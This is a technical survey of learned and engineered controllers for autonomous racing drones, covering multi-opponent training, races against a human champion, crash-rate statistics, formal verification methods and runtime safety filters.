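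On one simulated track, the trained policy slowed down after its opponent crashed. Its average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 m/s, and its speed through the last gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4 m/s. The reward explains this, because once the opponent is out, the policy can lose the points for leading only by failing to finish. Against a policy trained alone on gate progress, it won all 50 simulated races on an easier track and 42 of 50 on a harder one.

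A reward for winning doesn't account for the other drone's safety. In one real race, the leading drone flew wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival outward into the frame. The researchers present this as a learned blocking maneuver, which is reasonable in a race. It also shows that a policy can learn to benefit from another drone's crash if the reward doesn't penalize that crash.

The policy had also trained against only one opponent. The researchers flew it in three real races against an unfamiliar policy trained on gate progress with a bonus for overtaking. The unfamiliar policy flew badly on the real drone and lost to every other opponent. Yet the win-trained policy crashed in all three races, twice with a clear lead, and all three ended in draws. The researchers think the other drone's behavior put their policy in situations that had not come up in training. Three races are too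 few to estimate a crash rate, but they suggest that a policy that has learned to race one opponent can still fail against others.

### League training

Geles and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Zurich laboratory that built Swift, tried to solve this problem by varying the opponents. Their method, league training, puts four drones in each simulated race. One learns, and the other three fly with policies that stay fixed during that round.

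Three quarters of the time, the opponents are past versions of the learning policy. The program saves a copy every 100 rounds, which gives about 55 copies by the end, and picks copy $k$ out of $K$ with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{k^{0.9}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} j^{0.9}}$$

By the end of training, the newest copy is about 37 times as likely to be picked as the oldest. The learner therefore mostly faces strong opponents, but it still faces weak ones often enough to remember how to deal with them.

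The rest of the time, the opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 other policies. Four of these trained alone for speed and fly as if the track were empty. The other 16 are versions of four policies that trained together, saved at various stages of training. These react to other drones and fly a variety of racing lines.

An untrained controller would make little progress if it had to learn fast flight and avoidance at the same time, so the researchers introduce the difficulties gradually. At first, the controller cannot detect its opponents and can fly through them, but later it can both detect and hit them. The gates start at twice their real size and shrink to normal. Early flights mostly begin somewhere along the track, while 95 percent of late ones begin at the starting line, where the drones are closest together. A mid-air collision normally ends the flight, but in 10 percent of cases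 the simulator lets the drone continue, as real drones sometimes can.

The simulator also includes downwash, the jet of air below a drone, which disturbs any other drone that flies through it. At every step it releases 96 particles under each rotor at a speed of

$$v_i = \sqrt{\frac{T}{2\rho A}}$$

where $T$ is the rotor's thrust, $\rho$ the density of air and $A$ the area the propeller sweeps. For the drone in these experiments, that comes to about 7 m/s in hover and 18 m/s at full throttle. The particles spread out and slow down, and the simulator uses those near another drone to calculate the wind acting on it.

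Geles and colleagues call the simulated downwash a very coarse approximation, but training with it changed how policies flew. In a separate test, one drone circled half a meter above another without reacting to it. When the lower drone's policy had trained with downwash, the drone sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air and held its height. With a policy trained without downwash, it tended to fall behind and its height varied.

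The learning policy receives the relative position and velocity of every opponent. An attention network condenses this information for the rest of the policy. Because the network can combine any number of inputs in any order, the same policy can race against one opponent or seven. When the researchers replaced the attention network with a plain list of opponents, the policy hit gates more often than it hit other drones. The full training took about 27 hours on one graphics card.

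### Familiar partners and strangers

The researchers compared league training with three simpler methods in simulation. In one test, they ran 64,000 four-drone races between policies from all the methods. In another, each policy raced against copies of itself.

| Training | Average lap in mixed races | Four copies of one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | 85% probability of a collision at the first gate |
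| Four policies together | 5.02 s | About 60% of the race completed |
| Against its own past versions | 5.06 s | About 90% completed |
| League | 4.96 s | About 90% completed |

The 85 percent figure comes from an especially hard case for policies trained alone. All four copies tend toward the same racing line and start at equal distances from the first gate, so they often arrive at the same place at the same time. Different policies would spread out more, but the policies trained alone also failed to finish most of their mixed races.

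The policies trained together failed for another reason. They almost never collided with their usual partners, because each had settled on a line that the others left free. When four copies of one policy raced each other, all four headed for the same line, and none had needed to learn what to do when another drone was already there. League training prevents policies from dividing up the lines this way. Because the opponents keep changing, a policy can't rely on a free line and has to respond to where the other drones are.

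Averaged over races with one to eight copies, the crash rate was 78.0 percent for policies trained alone and 23.3 percent for league-trained ones. The league-trained policies' average lap was only 0.03 s slower.

When four copies raced, training against past versions alone did as well as the league, so the fixed pool of 20 policies was not necessary there. The pool helped in more crowded races and against mixed opponents. The mixed races somewhat favored the league, because two of the methods that supplied test opponents had also supplied policies for its training pool.

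### Racing Marvin Schaepper

The researchers then flew the league-trained policy, without further training, against Marvin Schaepper on the real Split-S track. Schaepper, who had raced against Swift in 2022 and was by then a five-time Swiss champion, had two hours of practice before the recorded flights. All the drones weighed 220 g and had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 6.5. They reached 22 m/s.

| Race | Policy's flights | Policy's completion | Schaepper's flights | Schaepper's completion |
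|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time trial | 13 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 12 | 92% | 4 | 58% |
| Four drones, no human | 12 | 91% | none | none |

Completion is the average share of the three-lap race that a pilot flew before crashing, so Schaepper's 53 percent is not the share of races he finished. The policy's 12 flights against him in the larger races came from only four races, and one collision can end two flights, so the sample is smaller than it looks. In one of the four races, two autonomous drones collided, which let Schaepper finish second. Otherwise, the autonomous drones finished ahead of him.

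The percentages are weaker evidence about caution than they appear, because Schaepper was usually behind from the start. In the time trials, the policy's best first lap was 1.09 s faster than his, and its best three-lap time was 1.04 s faster, so nearly the whole gap came from the first lap. From a flying start the two were almost equal, with best laps of 5.10 s and 5.19 s. The autonomous drones began each race from a hover, while Schaepper chose to take off from a podium. He said afterward that falling behind early leads a pilot to take riskier lines, and the recorded flights show him crashing as he tried to catch up.

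Geles and colleagues conclude that their policy keeps the same safety margin whether it is ahead or behind. The races against Schaepper hardly test this, since the policy seldom had to chase him. The races between autonomous drones are better evidence, because some of the drones must have been behind.

The large reduction in crashes from league training was shown only in simulation, not in real races against human pilots. In the five one-on-one races, the policy's drone and Schaepper's touched once, while Swift had lost four of 25 races to collisions with its opponents. These are too few races to tell the two collision rates apart, and the researchers did not race Schaepper against a policy trained alone.

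The policy also had a complete view of the race. Forty-two motion-capture cameras tracked every drone, and a desktop computer used their data to calculate the policy's commands. The policy received the position and velocity of opponents both in front of it and behind it, while Schaepper had only the image from his forward-facing camera. Training included measurement noise and missing opponent data, but a drone like MonoRace would first have to find the others in its own images, and many of them would be out of view.

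### Safety without explicit constraints

Geles and colleagues argue that such training can produce systems that are "safe by design rather than by restriction." They write that their policies learned to avoid collisions without explicit safety constraints. This is true in a narrow sense, because their system contains no safety filter to override dangerous commands and no position is off limits. But their reward does include closeness to other drones:

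$$r_t = (d_{t-1}-d_t) \;-\; 0.005\,\|\omega_t\| \;-\; r^{\text{prox}}_t \;+\; 0.01\,\frac{N-\text{rank}_t+1}{N}$$

The first two terms are gate progress and the usual penalty on rotation. The last depends on the drone's place among $N$ competitors. The proximity penalty applies within 20 cm of the nearest opponent and is

$$r^{\text{prox}}_t = (0.01\,\|v_t\| + 1)\,e^{-7(d_{\text{opp}}-0.1)/0.1}$$

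where $d_{\text{opp}}$ is the distance to that opponent in meters. At 20 m/s, a drone earns 0.4 points of progress per step. The proximity penalty is 0.04 points at a distance of 15 cm and 1.2 points at 10 cm, so it outweighs progress only in about the last 2 cm before the collision distance. A collision also costs a fixed point plus a small amount that grows with speed.

A crash that ends the flight also ends the progress reward, so the policy loses points for crashing even without a separate collision term. At the average race speed of about 14 m/s and with the discount factor used in training, the lost progress is worth roughly 19 points, far more than the explicit penalties. This supports part of the researchers' argument, since a policy can learn avoidance from the progress reward once training includes other drones that it can hit. The policies trained together also had opponents to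 avoid, yet they did much worse against copies of themselves, so the variety of opponents matters too.

It is still unclear how much the explicit terms contribute. The researchers varied the coefficient that multiplies speed in the proximity penalty and found that lower values made the drones faster but riskier. This test could not remove the penalty altogether, because the constant 1 in the formula remains even when the coefficient is zero. It does show that people chose how cautious the policy would be. At the chosen value, average completion with four copies was a little over 89 percent.

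The policy learned to avoid other drones in races of four. When eight copies of it raced together, the completion rate fell to 56 percent, so avoidance learned in smaller races may not work as well in more crowded ones.

The league reward also does little to change pace, because a policy in the lead still earns nearly all its reward by flying fast, as Swift did. Holding first place instead of last for a whole four-drone race is worth about 6 points, compared with about 225 for the progress made over three laps.

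In the mixed simulated races, policies trained alone, which ignored the other drones, took the largest share of first places, although they failed to finish most of their races. They were the fastest when they survived. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy may be preferable if only first place counts, and that the league policy is better under any scoring that rewards finishing consistently. Whether avoidance improves a racing policy therefore depends on what its designers want from the race, and if they also want the other drones to survive, a reward for speed doesn't include that goal.

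### Collision costs in engineered planners

An engineered planner can include the other drone explicitly. In *Strategizing at Speed*, a 2026 study at Delft, Papuc, Peters and colleagues made the drone behind responsible for staying at least 35 cm from the one in front, and their planner's cost function penalizes coming closer. Anyone reading the cost function can see which drone is supposed to yield, but this is hard to determine from a trained network.

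The explicit penalty alone did not prevent collisions. One planner, a contouring controller, assumed that its opponent would continue at constant velocity, and it often ran into opponents that didn't. A second planner solved for both drones' best responses to each other and overtook much more safely. When the simulator paused until both planners finished calculating, the second won every race.

When computing time counted, the planner lost that advantage at a top speed of only 3 m/s. It took about 60 ms on average to produce a plan and occasionally more than two seconds, long enough for the drone to drift off the track without a valid command. Papuc and colleagues then trained a network to produce similar plans in 3.5 ms using the same cost function, which still penalized collisions. The network beat the other planners in simulation and came out ahead in small sets of eight real races, again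 with motion capture. At 22 m/s, the speed reached in the Zurich races, a drone would travel 1.3 m during the slower planner's average calculation and 8 cm during the network's.

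## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

Flight tests of racing controllers usually consist of between three and a few dozen flights per controller. That is enough to compare lap times, which vary little from flight to flight, but measuring how often a drone crashes takes far more flights. Researchers who cannot run that many can search for failures in simulation, or try to prove that a controller will not fail under stated conditions.

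### Counting flights

M23, the most reliable of MonoRace's networks, completed 38 of its 43 flights, or 88.4 percent. Its true success rate, the share it would complete over very many flights in the same conditions, could be higher or lower. If $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ the number of flights, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

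Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time. For M23 the range is about 75 to 95 percent, so the network might crash in anywhere from one flight in twenty to one in four.

A record without any crashes is easier to analyze. If a drone crashes with probability $p$ on each flight, the chance of $n$ clean flights in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest crash rate that still gives such a record a 5 percent chance is

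$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Song and colleagues flew their 12 g drone five times without a crash, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to 45 percent per flight. *SkyDreamer* reports 15 clean flights of five laps each on small tracks, for which the limit is 18 percent. The researchers left out another flight, which they aborted because the software never registered that the drone had passed a gate. They then changed the software. If that flight counts as a failure, the limit rises to 26 percent.

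The table shows how many flights it would take to rule out a given crash rate at the same level of confidence.

| Crash rate to rule out | Flights needed with no crash | Flights needed with one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Flying 2,995 times would take about 250 hours at five minutes per flight, including the battery change. Comparing two controllers also takes many flights. A team would need to fly each one about 140 times to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 85 and 95 percent.

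These calculations assume that the flights are independent and that nothing changes between them. SkyDreamer's 75 laps don't count as 75 independent trials, because each flight included five laps. Racing teams also repair the drone and revise the software between flights. Bahnam and colleagues attributed most of M23's mishaps to development or hardware. It is reasonable to exclude those mishaps when judging the policy alone, but not when estimating the risk to people near the drone.

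### What more simulation can add

A team can run enough simulated flights to make the statistical uncertainty as small as it likes. M16 succeeded in 94 of 100 simulated runs, which gives a range of 88 to 97 percent for its success rate in simulation. A million runs would shrink that range to almost nothing, but the real drone's success rate might still be different.

MonoRace's simulator, for example, predicted lap times well but not crashes. The flight counts alone are weak evidence of this. M17 completed five of seven real flights, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 36 to 92 percent, a range that includes the simulator's figure of about 90 percent. The flight logs are much stronger evidence, because both crashes began with a saturated accelerometer, a fault the simulator could not produce.

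A more complete simulator can include the state estimator. The Delft team's ran the flight software with images arriving 17 ms late, and correcting for the delays reduced the typical position error in simulation from 0.289 to 0.103 m. Such a simulator still reproduces only the faults its designers thought of, and few designers would have included a fault such as a camera cable touching a storage drive.

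### Searching for rare failures

Even within a simulator, waiting for rare crashes wastes computing time. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they would occur, then corrects the estimated crash rate for the difference. If a drone crashes only in gusts more than four standard deviations above average, and gust strength follows a bell curve, about one flight in 32,000 will crash. Ordinary simulation would need about 7 million runs to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 7 percent.

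The tester can instead draw the gusts from a bell curve centered on four standard deviations, so that about half the runs crash. Each crash then counts with a weight of

$$w = e^{\,8-4z}$$

where $z$ is the gust's strength in standard deviations. A crash at $z=4$ counts as only 0.0003 of a crash, because such gusts are that much rarer in reality than in the test. A thousand runs now give the same accuracy as the 7 million.

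The method works only if the tester knows roughly which conditions cause crashes. If equally strong gusts from the opposite side also cause crashes, the altered simulation will almost never produce those gusts. The estimate will then be half the true rate but look just as precise.

Splitting needs less prior knowledge. The simulator saves the runs that come close to failure and restarts several copies of each with new random disturbances. Suppose a tenth of runs come within 30 cm of a gate frame, a tenth of those come within 20 cm, a tenth of those come within 10 cm, and a tenth of those hit it. The crash rate is then one in 10,000. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate each of these fractions.

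Other methods search for crashes without estimating how often they happen. An optimizer can adjust the wind, sensor errors and starting state to minimize the drone's smallest clearance from a gate. Adaptive stress testing also favors likely disturbances, so that it finds plausible crashes before bizarre ones. Engineers can fix the problems these crashes reveal, but a search that finds no crash may have missed the conditions that cause one.

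Random trials can mislead in the same way. Lin, Pinto and Bansal tested this on a simulated rover that steers around obstacles with an uncertain position estimate. They ran 10,000 trajectories with random estimation errors from each point on a grid. The results settled after about a tenth of the runs, but because the random errors mostly canceled out, the trials still missed many unsafe starting points that an exact worst-case calculation found.

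### Reachable sets

A proof has to cover every possible flight from a given set of starting states. One way is to calculate the reachable set, which contains all the states the drone can reach within a given time. If the set never touches an obstacle, no flight that satisfies the assumptions can hit one. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so verification programs calculate a simpler set that is certain to contain it.

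A small example shows the steps. A drone moves along a line, at distance $x$ from its target and with velocity $v$. A network with two neurons sets its acceleration $a$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x+v), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,-x-v), \qquad a = h_2 - h_1$$

The drone starts between 0.9 and 1.1 m from the target, with a velocity between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s, so $x+v$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The first neuron outputs a value in that range and the second outputs zero, so the acceleration lies between −1.2 and −0.8 m/s².

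One step of motion lasts 0.1 s, with $x' = x + 0.1v$ and $v' = v + 0.1a$. The new position lies between 0.89 and 1.11 m, and the new velocity between −0.22 and 0.02 m/s. These bounds are safe, but the velocity range is slightly wider than the true range of −0.20 to 0 m/s. Its lower bound combines the lowest starting velocity with the hardest braking, which the network commands only when the velocity is high.

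Each step starts from the bounds of the last one, so the excess builds up. The calculated bounds grow even though the controller in this example is stable and brings the drone to its target.

| Time | Calculated range of positions | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 m wide | 0.20 m wide |
| 0.5 s | 0.35 m | 0.26 m |
| 1 s | 0.68 m | 0.25 m |
| 2 s | 2.92 m | 0.11 m |

After two seconds, the bounds are almost twice as wide as one of the gates in Abu Dhabi. A program using them could not prove that the drone fits through, even though the drone would be less than 20 cm from its target.

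Better programs track how the quantities depend on each other. In the first step, $a$ equals $-x-v$ exactly, so substituting it gives $v' = 0.9v - 0.1x$ and the true range. A widely used method called CROWN carries linear expressions like this through a whole network. Where a neuron could be either on or off, no single line describes its output, so CROWN encloses it between two lines, which also include some values the neuron cannot produce. Programs can also split the starting set into smaller boxes and bound each one separately. This tightens the bounds, but halving the range of each of six variables already produces 64 boxes.

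### What verification has covered

In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) used what they call the standard quadrotor benchmark. The drone's state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. The network has two layers of 32 neurons, with about 1,400 weights, and imitates a model predictive controller that flies the drone to a target while avoiding two spheres.

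Their method bounds the network's output $f$ near the center $c$ of a box with its slope and curvature there:

$$f(c+\delta) \le f(c) + \nabla f(c)^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla^2 f(c)\,\delta + \tfrac{L}{6}\|\delta\|^3$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance from the center, and $L$ is a limit on how fast the curvature can change. The last term bounds the error left by the other terms. Halving every side of the box makes that term eight times smaller, so the method needs fewer boxes than one that uses only the slope. The new method bounded ten steps, or one second of flight, with about 120,000 boxes in 109 seconds, compared with 908,000 boxes and 320 seconds for the older method. At a tolerance ten times stricter, the new method still needed far fewer boxes but took 531 seconds, almost as long as the older method's 555.

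The benchmark leaves out most of what makes racing difficult. The simulated drone instantly takes the tilt the network commands. The model omits rotational dynamics, motors and air drag, and the network receives the drone's exact state.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) covered a longer flight with another six-number model, which includes drag. The network flew the drone around two obstacles to a goal in 20 steps of 0.4 s, and the bounds stayed clear of both obstacles. But this drone, too, could accelerate immediately in any direction. The table compares these two proofs with what a proof for a racing drone would have to cover.

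| | Network | Inputs | Commands | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 2 layers of 32 | 6 | 10 in 1 s | Tilts instantly |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | 3 layers of 24, 48 and 24 | 6 | 20 in 8 s | Accelerates instantly |
| MonoRace's fastest race | 3 layers of 64 | 24 | about 8,300 in 16.6 s | Rotation, motor lag, drag |
| SkyDreamer's small tracks | about 12 million weights | 4,096 pixels, plus sensor readings and gate positions | about 1,500 in 17 s | Rotation, motor lag, drag, camera |

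MonoRace's network is only about seven times as large as the one in the benchmark, and verification programs can handle much larger networks when they check a single output. The long sequence of commands is probably the greater obstacle, since each command loosens the bounds somewhat. The policy's inputs also switch to a new pair of gates whenever the drone passes one. If only part of the reachable set is through the gate, the program has to follow both cases.

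More realistic models make the bounds grow faster. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) used a simulated quadrotor model that includes rotation and compared the calculated sets of reachable states with the states reached in sampled flights. With a learned controller, the calculated set was typically 1.9 times as large as the sampled one over the basic test period and 18.6 times as large over a period five times longer. These figures exclude the 42 percent of cases in which the bounds became infinite. Splitting the range of starting attitudes into eight parts reduced the longer-period ratio to 6.2 and the infinite cases to 24 percent.

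Running on a graphics processor, their program took about 0.2 seconds to bound the states of six linked quadrotors, 72 variables in total, over 100 steps. The resulting position ranges averaged only 1.37 times the size of the ranges found by sampling. How fast the bounds grow therefore depends on the system and the flight as well as the number of variables.

### A drone outside the benchmarks

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) used existing verification tools to try to prove that a small glider would stay close to a straight descending path. The tools were not designed with such a vehicle in mind. The glider is a few centimeters across, is modeled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, and steers by shifting its center of mass. Its neural network has layers of six, four and one neurons, with fewer than 80 weights in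 total, and gives a command every half second.

Although the network was tiny, the aerodynamic equations were too complex for CORA, a program that computes reachable sets, so the researchers simplified them. For any reasonably large set of starting states, the bounds still grew exponentially and the program crashed. The researchers then let only the starting height vary and gave the other five variables exact starting values. They split the height range into pieces and used time steps of 0.01 s. Some calculations took more than eight hours. They showed that one network, trained to resist small input errors, would bring the glider close to the path after 20 seconds. The same test failed for an ordinary network.

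A second tool, Marabou, can check a network's output across all its inputs but does not model the vehicle's motion. It proved that the ordinary network always steers down when the glider is at least 46 units above the path. For the specially trained networks, that threshold was between 27 and 30 units. The training flights covered only about 41 units horizontally, and Kessler and colleagues call the guaranteed region "so wide as to be useless in real applications."

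Neither the CORA result nor the Marabou result proves what the researchers wanted. The CORA analysis accounted for the glider's motion, but only for 20 seconds and from a narrow set of starting conditions. The Marabou analysis covered all the inputs in the training range but could not show where the glider would go.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can fly almost identically and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. Chaudhury and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated wheeled vehicle. During training, their program calculates the reachable sets after every update and adds their volume to the quantity that training minimizes:

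$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vol}} = \sum_t \prod_i (\bar x_{t,i} - \underline x_{t,i})$$

where $\bar x_{t,i}$ and $\underline x_{t,i}$ are the upper and lower bounds on variable $i$ at step $t$. When they gave this term more weight, the vehicle's sampled paths hardly changed, but the calculated bounds became much tighter.

Training can also extend a proof beyond a fixed time. In one test, the bounds at step 23 lay entirely inside those at step 22, so a vehicle within the step-22 bounds will stay there however long it drives. Such an invariant set suits a vehicle that stops near a goal, but a racing drone would need a repeating series of sets around the track.

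Shen and Chou trained networks with a similar penalty and found that tracking became only slightly worse, while the bounds moved much closer to the sampled sets. The penalty encourages small sets but does not guarantee safe ones, so the trained network still needs a separate check. None of these studies applied the penalty to a racing policy. It could make such a policy slower, because a policy that turns sharply close to a gate must react strongly to small changes in position, and strong reactions widen the bounds.

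### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and uncertain state estimates

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the crash. It gives each state a number, $V$, which is the smallest clearance the vehicle will have from then on if everything outside its control goes as badly as possible. A state is safe if $V$ is positive. For a fixed controller $\pi$, the calculation starts at the final time, where $V$ is simply the current clearance $l(x)$, and moves back one small step at a time:

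$$V_t(x) = \min\Big\{\,l(x),\; \min_{d,\,e} V_{t+\Delta t}\big(x + f(x,\pi(x+e),d)\,\Delta t\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f$ gives the vehicle's motion, $d$ is a disturbance such as wind, and $e$ is the error in the state estimate. The vehicle moves from its true state $x$, but the controller responds to the estimated state $x+e$. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes this error, which standard versions of the method leave out. The error matters in racing because several of MonoRace's crashes began with a wrong state estimate.

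They tested it on an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centerline. They measured a network's errors in estimating position and heading on a set of test images. They then proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stayed within a bound that covered 99.68 percent of those measured. With a slightly wider bound, covering 99.7 percent, the same controller was no longer safe, but the researchers found other controller gains that were safe.

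The remaining third of a percent could matter on a fast drone. If one estimate in 300 fell outside the bound, a camera taking 90 images a second would produce a bad estimate every three to four seconds. A single bad image rarely causes a crash, but after such an error the proof no longer applies. A bound large enough to cover every fault would not help much, because a saturated accelerometer could make MonoRace's position estimate drift so fast that few states near a gate would be safe with an error that large.

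Lin and colleagues also let the error grow with time. Their rover saves energy by driving with its lights off, but its position becomes less certain every second, so they calculated how long it could drive before it had to turn the lights on. Designers could use a similar calculation to find how long a drone can fly without a usable image.

The method gives tighter bounds than programs that enclose the possible states in boxes or similar shapes and move those shapes forward in time. On a simplified rover problem, a popular program of that kind marked an unsafe region 1.9 times as large as the method's over half a second, and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. However, the researchers needed a separate verifier to bound a neural network's outputs, which took about 30 minutes for the full rover problem.

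The main limitation is the size of the grid. The aircraft and the rover each have three state variables, and the aircraft's grid of 101 points per variable has about a million points, which took no more than two seconds to process. A grid with 100 points for each of a quadrotor's six position and velocity variables has $10^{12}$ points, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Adding attitude and rotation makes 12 variables and $10^{24}$ points, far more than any computer can store. Researchers can train a network to approximate $V$ without a grid, but they have to verify that network too.

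### Lyapunov functions and the geometric controller

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, usually something like an energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number always falls during flight, the drone must approach the target. This proof holds for unlimited time and does not require following the flight step by step.

For the drone on a line, with its acceleration continuously set to $-x-v$, one such function is

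$$W = x^2 + xv + v^2, \qquad \dot W = 2xv + v^2 + (x+2v)\,a = -W$$

So $W$ decreases exponentially from any starting point. The proof takes two lines of algebra and holds for all time, whereas the step-by-step bounds became useless after two seconds.

Now suppose the motors can produce at most 1 m/s². At 3 m from the target, moving away at 2 m/s, the controller requests −5 m/s², but the motors produce only −1 m/s². Then $\dot W$ is 9 instead of −19, so $W$ rises. The drone may still recover, but this proof no longer shows that it will. The proof still holds wherever $W$ is at most 0.75, because the requested acceleration never exceeds the limit there. It therefore covers a drone that starts at rest within 87 cm of the target.

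Lee, Leok and McClamroch's proof for the geometric controller has the same structure. Its energy for attitude is

$$E = \tfrac12\,e_\omega^\top J e_\omega + k_R(1-\cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the actual and desired attitudes. This is the energy of a pendulum, with the upside-down position at $2k_R$. The controller's torque cancels the other terms in the equation of rotation and leaves a damping term, so $E$ cannot increase. A drone that starts with less than $2k_R$ can therefore never reach an error of 180 degrees, the one angle at which the controller gives no correction. A small extra term in $E$ then proves that the error shrinks exponentially. For position, exponential convergence also requires the attitude error to start below 90 degrees.

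Motor limits enter this proof in the same way as in the small example. If the motors deliver a torque that differs from the commanded one by $\Delta\tau$, then

$$\dot E = -k_\omega\|e_\omega\|^2 + e_\omega^\top\Delta\tau$$

A wrong value for the drone's inertia adds a similar error. Small errors leave the drone slightly off its desired attitude. When the motors saturate, as they do in race-winning flight, $\Delta\tau$ can be large enough to make $E$ rise, and the proof fails.

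Hand-designed controllers at the limit depend on flight tests as much as learned ones do. The proof for MPCC++ covers hard walls, but the controller flew with soft ones. Its ten runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 26 percent. Away from the limit, the geometric controller has the advantage of a proof that covers a large set of states, and engineers can see from a formula where that set ends.

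A learned policy can have a Lyapunov function too, and Shen and Chou cite several projects that use network verifiers to check one. It is hard to find a suitable function and then confirm that it decreases everywhere in the region. For a network, confirming this means dividing the region into many small boxes and bounding the network's outputs over each. A racing policy also has no target state at which to settle, and the gate-progress reward doesn't specify a path, so there is no obvious error for the function to measure.

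### Reading a network's internal estimates

Engineers can also inspect what a network has inferred about its situation. SkyDreamer allows this for a policy that flies from camera images. One network marks the pixels that belong to gates. A second combines this mask with measured body rates and motor speeds to update a memory 90 times a second, and the policy turns that memory into motor commands. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the drone's true position, velocity, attitude, camera angles and physical parameters from the same memory.

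The researchers checked the decoded values in simulation on 20 drones with different properties, all of which completed their flights. The standard deviation was 10 to 15 cm for position errors and about 0.5 m/s for velocity errors. The decoder identified the maximum motor speed and the thrust coefficient well, usually within about a second. It could not recover drag, and some of the other estimates drifted. The flights lasted 2,000 steps, much longer than the 256-step sequences used in training.

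In one real flight, the battery ran so low that the maximum motor speed fell by about 30 percent, below the range used in training. The decoded estimate followed the drop, so an engineer watching it could have seen the loss of power as it happened. The drone also changed its path and completed all five laps.

The decoded state also helps with debugging, because engineers can replay a recorded flight's images and commands through a revised model and see whether the position estimate improves, without flying again. The flight software also uses the decoded position to register when the drone has passed a gate. The aborted flight failed when a small error kept the estimate from crossing the threshold for registering a gate.

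A decoder can read those values accurately even if the policy does not act on them. In some training runs the parameter estimates were less accurate and drifted noticeably, yet the drone flew about as well. So either the policy was using information that the decoder misread, or it did not need those parameters. Engineers could test whether the policy uses the decoded motor speed by changing the memory so that this value falls and checking whether the drone then flies more cautiously.

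The readout could still serve as a warning. On a larger track, SkyDreamer completed five of six flights at up to 21 m/s and crashed in the sixth. A calibration before the flight had shown that the drone's camera angles were outside the range used in training, which probably explains the crash. SkyDreamer estimates those angles during flight to within about one degree, at least for cameras inside that range. A simple check on the estimates might have caught the problem, but the researchers did not test their accuracy outside the training range.

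## Safeguards in flight and aviation certification

Nobody has yet proved that a learned racing policy will keep a real drone clear of gates and walls. A drone can still fly with such a policy if a simpler controller on board can take over before a crash becomes unavoidable. Engineers then have to verify the simpler controller and the rule for switching to it, but not the policy.

### A simple backup and a switch

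The classic arrangement of this kind is called Simplex. Engineers originally proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller that need not be trusted normally steers the vehicle, a simple, safe controller serves as the backup, and a monitor switches between them. In the version that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the monitor also returns control to the high-performance controller once the vehicle is safe and stable.

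*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the controller it replaces. On a racing drone, it could be a geometric controller that brakes to a hover. The proof for that controller fails once the motors saturate, so the drone has to switch early enough to brake without saturating them, and choosing when to switch is the hard part.

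*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the recoverable set as the states from which the backup controller, once switched on, can avoid every obstacle and, within a fixed time, reach a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as a hover in free space. Reachability analysis can compute the states from which safety is still possible, as Lin and colleagues explain, but not for a model with as many variables as a full quadrotor model. Many filters instead simulate the backup from the drone's current state repeatedly during the flight.

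### The barrier inequality

Simplex replaces the whole command. A safety filter can also change a command only as much as safety requires, and the usual tool for this is a control barrier function. It gives each state $x$ a number $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In the simplest form of the condition that Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, use, every command $u$ must satisfy

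$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a drone that starts in the safe set stays there. At each step the filter finds the command closest to the policy's that meets the condition.

Take a drone that flies straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is $d$, its speed is $v$, and it can brake at up to $a = 10$ m/s². It needs $v^2/2a$ to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over:

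$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the filter allows an acceleration $u$ toward the wall, $h$ changes at the rate $-v - vu/a$. Putting this into the inequality gives

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are as follows.

| Distance from the wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20 m | 10 m/s² |
| 35 m | 15 m | 5 m/s² |
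| 30 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 25 m | 5 m | −5 m/s² |
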